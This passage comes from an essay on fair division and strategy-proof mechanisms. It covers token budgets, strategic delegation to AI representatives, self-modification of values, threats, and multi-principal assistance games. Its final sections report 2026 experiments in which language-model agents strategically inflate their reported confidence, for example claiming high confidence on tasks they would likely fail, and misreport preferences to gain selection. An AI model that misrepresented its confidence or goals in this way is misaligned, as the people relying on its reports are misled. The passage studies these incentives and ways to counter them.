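Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish generalized this in *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2019). In a market with equal budgets, nobody prefers another party's purchase to their own, since they could have bought it themselves. A party that lies receives what an honest party with the reported preferences would have received. If the lie barely changes the prices, the liar could have afforded the same purchase if it had reported honestly, so lying gains it almost nothing. Azevedo and Budish show that lying also gains almost nothing in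 a large class of other mechanisms where nobody envies anyone else, provided there are many parties and each is uncertain what the others will report.

Braverman's mechanism extends token prices to choices that affect everyone. Parties report their utilities and receive equal budgets of tokens. In each of many simulated rounds, each party chooses a weight for its utilities, and the mechanism picks the plan with the highest weighted total. It then charges each party for the weighted utility that the others lose because it participates. Each plan's final probability is the share of rounds in which the mechanism picked it.

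In the running example, B wins if both parties choose a weight of 1. Q then pays 0.2 tokens, because without Q the mechanism would have picked A, which is worth 0.2 more to P. P pays nothing, so it can afford to raise its weight. Once P's weight is 1.5 times Q's, A and B tie and cost the same number of tokens to win. With equal budgets, each party then wins half the rounds, as under random dictatorship, because P's larger weight offsets Q's higher stakes.

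The mechanism does better than random dictatorship when there is a good compromise. If P and Q each value the other's favourite at 0 and a third plan at 0.9, the third plan wins every round, while random dictatorship would never pick it. By Hylland's impossibility theorem, a rule that reaches such compromises and respects unanimity can't be fully strategy-proof. Braverman instead proves a conditional result for utilities between 0 and 1. If a party, looking back over all the rounds, could have gained at most a small amount ε by choosing different weights within its budget, then at the prices it faced, misreporting its utilities could have gained it at most 2ε.

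The group can check this condition after running the mechanism, but Braverman leaves open when it will hold. The result also takes the other parties' weights as given, so it doesn't cover a party that lies to change how the others spend their tokens. This gap matters most when there are only a few parties.

### Dividing something very large once

Suppose a few parties must divide a huge territory or fund once and for all. They could split it into a hundred regions or periods of use and give each party a budget of influence over all of them. This creates many decisions, but not necessarily independent ones, as the theorem on quotas requires. If P wants to farm every region and Q wants to leave every region wild, they face the same decision a hundred times. Neither party has a less important region to give up, so the budget does little more than replace an even lottery with equal shares.

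The group also has no record of similar divisions from which to estimate a quota. Even with a good estimate, some parties may not accept the result. Jackson and Sonnenschein describe a seller with 500 linked potential sales who happens to value all the objects highly. The seller has to report low values for many of them, and so expects to lose by taking part. They propose letting any party cancel the whole package after seeing the results. Parties would rarely want to cancel when there are many independent decisions, but a party with vital interests in every region might do so every time.

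Splitting the resource into more pieces doesn't reduce market power either. If P and Q divide a hundred units each of X and Y instead of one, Q's lie still raises its utility by 29%, because Q still holds half of all the tokens. The gains from lying shrink as the number of parties grows, but dividing P into a hundred delegates wouldn't reduce them if the delegates all acted together.

A party that cares about only one region can spend its whole budget there. If each party has 100 tokens under quadratic voting, a party that cares equally about all hundred regions casts one vote in each, while the single-minded party casts ten votes in its region, enough to outvote nine parties that spread their votes evenly. With storable votes, it could outvote 99. The group may want this if the region is that party's homeland. But a party with a mild preference about one region and no interest in the rest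 would cast the same ten votes, because it has no use for influence elsewhere.

Splitting the resource by time brings further difficulties. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that quotas can work over time if parties are patient enough. But if a party values each period half as much as the one before, all the later periods together never matter more than the first, however many there are. Parties may also not know their future stakes. In Braverman's example, a party has enough tokens for half the rounds. Each purchase is worth 1 in the first half of the rounds, and either 2 or 0 in the second half. A party that spends early may miss out on twice as much later, but one that waits may get nothing.

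### Stakes within and between parties

How a party divides its budget of influence shows which decisions matter most to it, but not whether they matter more to it than to others. Under quadratic voting, a party with stakes of 2 and 1 casts the same votes as a party with stakes of 2,000 and 1,000. Braverman considers this limit unavoidable without money, for the same reason that groups normalize reports.

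Jackson and Sonnenschein's method doesn't require comparisons between parties. The quota helps the group learn when a decision matters more than usual to P or to Q. But many target rules are efficient, some more favourable to P and some to Q, and the group has to choose among them before anyone reports. If it believes that P generally has more at stake than Q, it has to base that belief on something other than their reports.

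A party's influence on one decision also depends on what else is on the agenda. Casella and Sanchez note that their participants' points show only how much each proposition mattered relative to the other three. Parties can therefore gain by manipulating the agenda, much as they can under normalization by proposing options that others dread. Suppose P has stakes of 3 and 4 in two decisions and casts 3 and 4 votes. If Q adds a proposal that P has a stake of 12 in defeating, P does best to cast 1.2, 1.5 and 4.6 votes, and it loses more than 60% of its influence on the original decisions. Q doesn't need to want the proposal to pass. P could ignore it and save its votes for the other decisions, but if everyone who dreads the proposal does the same, it may pass.

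## AI representatives and deliberately extreme preferences

A party that sends a representative can gain without anyone making a false statement. Suppose P sends an AI system to report utilities for the three plans. P could tell the system that its true utilities are 1, 0.8 and 0 but instruct it to declare 1, 0.6 and 0. Or P could build a system whose own utility for B is 0.6 and let it report honestly. Under the summing rule with range normalization, either system makes A win instead of B, just as P's own lie did.

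An auditor can catch the lying system by comparing what it declares with what it knows, or with how it chooses when nothing depends on its report. The honest system passes the same tests, because it declares 0.6 for B and chooses a gamble between A and C over B whenever A's chance is above 60%. The auditor would have to compare it with P itself to see the difference.

For every false report P could make, P could build a representative that makes the same report honestly, so the manipulations in the earlier sections all carry over. The protections carry over too, because sending a truthful representative with different preferences has the same effect as a false report from P. If a rule is strategy-proof, P can't gain by sending such a representative.

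A liar can adjust its report to each decision, but a representative with distorted goals applies them to everything it decides. If the system that values B at 0.6 must choose between B and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, it takes the gamble, which is worth 0.7 to P, even though B is worth 0.8 to P. P therefore does best to limit what the system decides, or to replace it after the vote.

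### When a different delegate pays

Economists call this strategic delegation. Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s that a bargainer can gain by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change, or whose incentives differ from the bargainer's own. The other side then has to offer what the agent will accept, even if the bargainer would have settled for less.

Suppose P and Q can build something that costs 12 and is worth 10 to each of them. Both must agree, and their delegates split the cost so that each delegate gains equally by its own values:

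| Value to P's delegate | Value to Q's delegate | P pays | Q pays | P's true gain | Q's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | nothing built | nothing built | 0 | 0 |

P gains by sending a delegate who barely wants the project. If Q does the same, the delegates think the project is worth less than it costs, and both parties lose.

Whether a reluctant delegate helps depends on the voting rule. Harstad (2010), in *Strategic delegation and voting rules*, argues that a delegate biased towards the status quo may negotiate better, but an enthusiastic one is more likely to join the majority coalition. Suppose two of three parties can build the project and make the third help pay for it. Whoever assembles the majority will look for a partner that asks for little in return, so a reluctant delegate may be left out. Harstad finds that a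 larger majority requirement leads parties to choose more conservative delegates, which makes change less likely, and that poor protection for minorities has the opposite effect.

In a draft of the same paper, Harstad (2008) adds that the appropriate voting rule always achieves optimal delegation. But a group whose members can walk away may need everyone's consent, and then it can't choose its majority requirement freely. An equalizing rule puts parties in a similar position. It protects each of them from ending up below the default and rewards those that seem hard to satisfy.

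In open bargaining, a reluctant delegate helps P only if Q believes the delegate is reluctant. Otherwise P's claim about the delegate is no more credible than a false claim about P's fallback. If Q can inspect the delegate's goals, the claim becomes credible. Better tools for inspecting AI systems would therefore make lying harder but strategic delegation more effective.

### Parties that change their own values

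A party could also change itself instead of using a delegate. Forethought is a research organization that studies how advanced AI could shape the future. Its essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) predicts that technology will let people alter their nature dramatically. Some might upload their minds and then modify them.

A party could gain under the equalizing rule by changing its own preferences. When P's utility was its share of a resource and Q's was the square root of its own share, Q got only 38%, because a small share nearly satisfied it. If Q changes itself so that its utility is proportional to its share, each party gets half. By Q's original values, its utility rises from 0.62 to 0.71. Q's new report is true, and comparing Q with its representative would reveal no discrepancy.

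Such changes could also destroy the best opportunities for compromise. In an online summary of the essay he wrote with Fin Moorhouse, Will MacAskill gives the example of environmentalists who want to preserve ecosystems and utilitarians who want to spread joy. Both groups could get most of what they want if the environmentalists controlled the Earth and the utilitarians settled distant galaxies. If the environmentalists made themselves want every galaxy left wild, they might obtain more galaxies, but no division could then nearly satisfy both groups. Forethought considers gains from trade especially unlikely between groups that value each extra unit of resources as much as the last, and an equalizing rule rewards parties for acquiring these preferences.

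The group could defend itself by using the preferences that parties had before anyone knew the rule. But people also change their values for good reasons, such as new arguments, and a fixed date would ignore those changes too. The choice of date can matter even if nobody acts strategically. Forethought points out that people who are already very rich may have satisfied the desires that level off quickly, leaving those that keep growing with wealth. An early agreement could satisfy the same people with far fewer resources.

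### Threats

Unlike exaggeration, which changes what the group believes about someone's preferences, a threat makes refusal worse for the other person. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits herself to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources. She doesn't need to misstate her preferences or claim that anything matters to her.

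Suppose P and Q divide one unit by the Nash solution, each values its share in proportion to its size, and each gets 0 if the talks fail. Each then receives half. Now suppose P can commit to an action worth −0.5 to Q if the talks fail. If P's share is x, Q's gain from the remaining 1 − x is now 1.5 − x. The product x(1.5 − x) is largest when x is 0.75, so P gets three quarters without misreporting any values.

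The group can remove this advantage by measuring gains from a default in which nobody acts in order to harm anyone else. P may still carry out its threat outside the procedure, so the group also needs a way to prevent that. Under a summing rule with range normalization, P doesn't need to commit to the threat, because having the harmful act on the list of options stretches Q's scale, as plan D did earlier.

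Exaggeration mostly moves resources from one party to another, but carrying out a threat makes the world worse for its target. Forethought warns that even a small risk of this could remove much of the future's expected value, because many moral views give bad outcomes more weight than good ones, and some bad outcomes may take few resources to produce. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people who refuse to make threats could lose most of their resources to extortion. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in depth.

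Self-modification makes threats harder to distinguish from preferences. MacAskill mentions groups that modify or bind themselves to produce things others consider bad unless they receive more resources. One way to recognize a threat is to ask whether Alice would still mistreat the animals if Bob had nothing to give her. At first she wouldn't, but she would if she made herself enjoy cruelty. She would then have a sincere preference, which the rule would count. A ban on threats therefore also needs to exclude preferences acquired after a fixed date, set before Alice changed herself.

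### One AI that learns from everyone

A group could prevent parties from choosing their own representatives by using one AI system for everybody, which could learn what people want by watching what they do. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) study this arrangement in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In an ordinary assistance game, an AI helps one person whose goals it doesn't know at first, so that person has good reason to teach it well. When the AI serves several people with different goals, each has a reason to mislead it.

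In their main case, each person demonstrates how to do a task. The AI infers rewards that would explain the demonstrations and then acts to earn those rewards. A common method describes behaviour by countable features, such as the time spent in each place. It searches for rewards under which the AI's behaviour would, on average, have the same feature totals as the demonstrations.

Suppose two people show a household robot how to divide its time between the garden and the kitchen. The robot matches the average of their demonstrations, so someone who wants it in the garden 60% of the time may spend the whole demonstration there. People exaggerate their preferences to pull the average towards their own ideal, as members do when a group averages their budget proposals.

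Fickinger and colleagues show how to compute such a demonstration when there are N people and the strategist knows what the others have demonstrated:

1. Work out the feature totals of the behaviour that the strategist would like from the AI.
2. Multiply these totals by N and subtract the other people's totals. The result is the demonstration that would bring the average exactly to the strategist's ideal.
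3. That demonstration may be impossible, so find the possible one whose totals come closest, measured by squared distance.

The third step is a least-squares problem with linear constraints. Computers can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so the group can't rely on good lies being hard to find. The method uses closeness to the ideal behaviour as a proxy for the strategist's utility, so it may not always find the lie that benefits the strategist most.

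In an earlier paper of the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) tested a similar method in a 5-by-6 gridworld, a simple simulated environment in which an agent moves between squares. Each demonstration lasted 40 steps, and three features determined the rewards. The strategist weighted these features 0.9, 1 and 0. Whether the strategist gained by lying depended on how far the two people disagreed. Honesty worked best when the other person cared only about the first feature, but when the other person cared only about the third, which was worthless to the strategist, the program found a dishonest demonstration that worked better.

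### Making demonstrations costly to fake

Gibbard's theorem covers demonstrations, since they are a kind of message, but it assumes that people care only about the outcome. In practice, a demonstration can have consequences of its own. Someone who spends a day in the garden to influence a robot's estimate of their preferences can't spend that day elsewhere.

Fickinger and colleagues represent this by giving each person β times the reward from their own demonstration, plus the reward from what the AI does afterwards. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M and β is greater than M, everyone has a best demonstration that doesn't depend on what the others do. When each demonstration is a single choice, this is because faking lowers a person's demonstration reward by at least one unit, which counts β times, and can gain them at most M from the AI's choice. For demonstrations with many steps,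 the same argument works if M is the highest possible reward for the whole demonstration.

If rewards needn't be whole numbers, the weight β must be greater than M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. For P and Q, M is 1 and γ is 0.2, because P values A at 1 and B at 0.8, so the weight must be above 5. If P valued B at 0.999, the weight would have to be above 1,000. No single weight is enough for every set of preferences, but a smaller weight still helps.

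Fickinger and colleagues show this for a plurality vote with three voters, three options and random tie-breaking. Each voter's utilities add up to 1. They call a voter's utilities manipulable if that voter's best vote depends on how the others vote. Raising β from 0 to 1 reduces the manipulable share of possible utilities from one third to one ninth.

To see where these fractions come from, suppose a voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two votes go to her second and third choices. If she votes for her favourite, the result is a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins, and she gets 0.4. With β at 0, she votes for her second choice, as would anyone who valued their second choice above 1/3. With β at 1, she also receives the value of the option she votes for, so voting honestly is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying is worth 0.4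 + 0.4 = 0.8. Only voters who like their top two options almost equally still lie.

In the gridworld, the strategist became honest when β was above 100, and total welfare rose significantly. Whether real demonstrations carry that much weight depends on the setting. In the earlier paper, the weight increases with the number of demonstrations and decreases with the number of times the AI acts afterwards. People therefore have a strong reason to misrepresent their preferences to a system that watches them for a week and then acts for years.

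Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users, on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where people would have faced worse consequences for racist messages.

Demonstrations that require a sacrifice also reveal little about how strongly people prefer an option. Suppose two people value three options at 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, 0.4, 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. To measure intensity better, Fickinger and colleagues propose that the AI let people take turns acting over several rounds and reward each person for an action only the first time they choose it. People who prefer rewards sooner would then choose actions in order, from their favorite to their least favorite.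 An action earns 1/t points each time someone chooses it in round t. Half the time, the AI picks an action with probability proportional to its points. Otherwise, it picks one uniformly at random.

With M possible actions, the best total utility is at most on the order of √(M log M) times the expected total, or roughly 21 times for 100 actions, ignoring constants. However, the scheme uses only people's rankings, not how strongly they hold them. The earlier paper makes people's utilities comparable through unit-sum normalization, which assumes that each person's utilities add up to the same amount.

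### Experiments with language-model agents

In 2026, several research groups gave language models private information and tested whether the models would report it truthfully. Two of the experiments were about preferences, given as rankings in one and as valuations in money in the other. The other two were about confidence, meaning the stated chance of being right. None of the researchers asked the models to report stakes on a normalized scale.

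In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had copies of GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash represent five applicants competing for five places. Each applicant knew everyone's preferences and submitted a ranking of the places. They ran 100 trials for each combination of five assignment rules, three cover stories and five sets of preferences.

The models nearly always reported their true preferences when applicants chose places in random order. They also did so under deferred acceptance, a strategy-proof rule that tentatively assigns each place to its best applicant so far until all applications are in. Under the Boston rule, acceptances are final in every round, so an applicant that misses its first choice can lose its second as well. The models often misreported their preferences under this rule, and those that did often got places they preferred.

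For the two sets of preferences where the models can be compared with people, the models were truthful in 95% of cases under deferred acceptance, and people in about 55%. Under a manipulable variant of that rule, the models were truthful in 87% of cases and people in about 70%. Lies under this variant often failed to help the liar.

However, the models sometimes departed from the theory. Under top trading cycles, in which applicants trade their priorities and can't gain by lying, Gemini told the truth in only about 70% to 90% of cases. Efficiency and honesty were lower when the prompt described a job market instead of admissions to high schools or nurseries. The models sometimes named a rule and its best strategy without being told either, so part of their honesty may come from textbook knowledge, which a group that invents a new rule can't rely on.

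Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, studied reported valuations in a sealed-bid auction with three bidders. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so the best strategy was to bid one's true value. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value of 90 in all 30 trials. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one of 30, with winning bids between 75 and 100. The bidder with the highest value won every time. The smaller model's bids averaged slightly below its true value, which looks more like imprecision than exaggeration. Bids report how strongly a bidder wants something, but payments gave these bidders a common unit that groups sharing resources by normalized preferences lack.

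In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how payoffs affect the confidence that AI agents report. Six agents built on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 200 web-search queries, and a coordinator used the two contributions with the highest reported confidence. The researchers kept each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asked it to report its confidence again under different payoffs. When selection was rewarded, agents reported confidence that was 0.218 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when the request was neutral. Of the agents that could cross the cutoff for selection by exaggerating, 95.8% did.

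An accuracy score reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. This is because a small exaggeration d lowers an agent's accuracy score only in proportion to d², while crossing the cutoff brings a fixed benefit. An agent just below the cutoff therefore gains by exaggerating, however heavily the accuracy score counts.

The proposed remedy subtracts the benefit of being selected and charges each agent for the loss its selection causes the others. It also checks a random sample of answers and rewards agents for useful answers and accurate confidence. Each agent then does better by reporting honestly than by reporting anything else. In a test where the agents could look up the expected payoff of every possible report, the average gap between reported and actual confidence was 0.325 with the accuracy score alone and 0.014 with the full scheme. The share crossing the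 cutoff fell from 75.3% to 0.8%. A simpler scheme that only subtracted the benefit and scored accuracy had a slightly smaller average gap (0.007) but a slightly larger share crossing the cutoff (2.1%).

The guarantee holds only if the designer knows exactly how much agents benefit from being selected. When the estimate was off by 5%, the full scheme selected the right agents in the right order only 46.5% of the time, and the simpler scheme did so about 15% of the time. Checking a tenth of the answers kept the incentives right on average but made the payments at least 15 times as variable.

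*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tested whether reputation keeps an agent honest. In each of its game's two rounds, an AI reports high or low confidence in a task, and a user then decides whether to delegate it. If she doesn't, the AI earns no fee and she doesn't learn whether it would have succeeded. The researchers told gpt-oss-120b its true chance of success, either 85% or 15%, and collected 4,000 reports under varying beliefs and weights on the future. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, and low confidence on fewer than 2% of the tasks it would probably complete.

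The prompt told the model that it was strategic and should maximize its payoff, so the experiment shows how it responds to incentives, not how often it would deceive a user unprompted. The same pattern appeared on real mathematics questions. The model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points without the game and about 19 with it. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 0.285 without the game to 0.139 with it.

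Users who took the reports in the original game at face value would lose 68% of the possible gains from delegation. Even if they knew exactly how the model distorted its reports, 71% of that loss would remain, because the model often gave the same report for hard and easy tasks. All-or-nothing reports of utility lose information about stakes in the same way.

Arghal and colleagues also prove that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in their game. If the user expected honesty, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so a false claim wouldn't damage the agent's reputation.

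### What checks can verify

An auditor can test an agent's claims of 70% confidence by counting how many of those answers were right, but no similar test exists for claims about stakes. Even an inspector who could observe every choice P and Q would ever make, including choices between gambles, couldn't tell whether P loses more from B than Q loses from A, because choices don't determine the unit of each party's utility.

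Inspecting an AI representative doesn't show how its stakes compare with those of others. Doubling all the rewards it is designed to maximize leaves its best choices unchanged, so the size of those rewards is as arbitrary as the scale of reported preferences. A theory of well-being might supply a common unit, but the comparison would then come from the theory, and inspection could only confirm the facts the theory relied on.

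Audits can verify that a representative's report matches what it knows or what its party told it. They can also verify facts behind a claim, such as whether a reservoir would flood P's land or whether P has another offer. But they can't detect a representative that honestly reports extreme goals. The audited scoring scheme also needs answers that somebody can mark right or wrong, and benefits measured in the same units as the payments.

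Inspecting an AI representative's goals can show which gambles it would accept, whether anyone has changed its goals since a given date, and perhaps whether it would carry out a threat. To learn whether the representative is more extreme than its party, the inspector needs separate evidence of what the party wants. The party can distort that evidence, and if it has changed its own values, the inspector will find no difference between them and the representative's goals.

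**Penalties** deter lies only if the chance of detection times the size of the penalty exceeds the gain, with penalty and gain both measured in the liar's own utility. P's lie gains it 0.2. If the group catches one lie in ten, the penalty must lower P's utility by more than 2, twice the difference between P's best and worst plans. The group would therefore have to take something from P outside the decision, and it doesn't know how much a given penalty would hurt P compared with Q. Penalizing all extreme reports would also punish parties that sincerely hold extreme preferences.

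**A party's past sacrifices** are better evidence of what it cares about. If P once gave up 40 hectares of forest to keep 10 by the river, it probably valued those 10 at least as much as the 40. Token budgets are designed to produce this kind of evidence. But if Q gave up only 20 hectares for a similar plot, Q didn't necessarily care less, since P may have owned 5,000 hectares and Q only 50. Fickinger and colleagues raise the same problem for votes that people pay for, because willingness to pay is hard to link to utility when wealth is unequal.

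Such histories are most reliable if the choices were made before anyone expected them to count. A newly built AI system has no such history of its own, and the history of a party that has changed its values reflects its old values. Once parties know that the group will consult their records, they may make any choice to influence the later division, and they have reason to fake their preferences whenever that division matters enough to them. A party hoping for a share of something far larger than anything it owns could have reason to keep making sacrifices for years to support the pretense.
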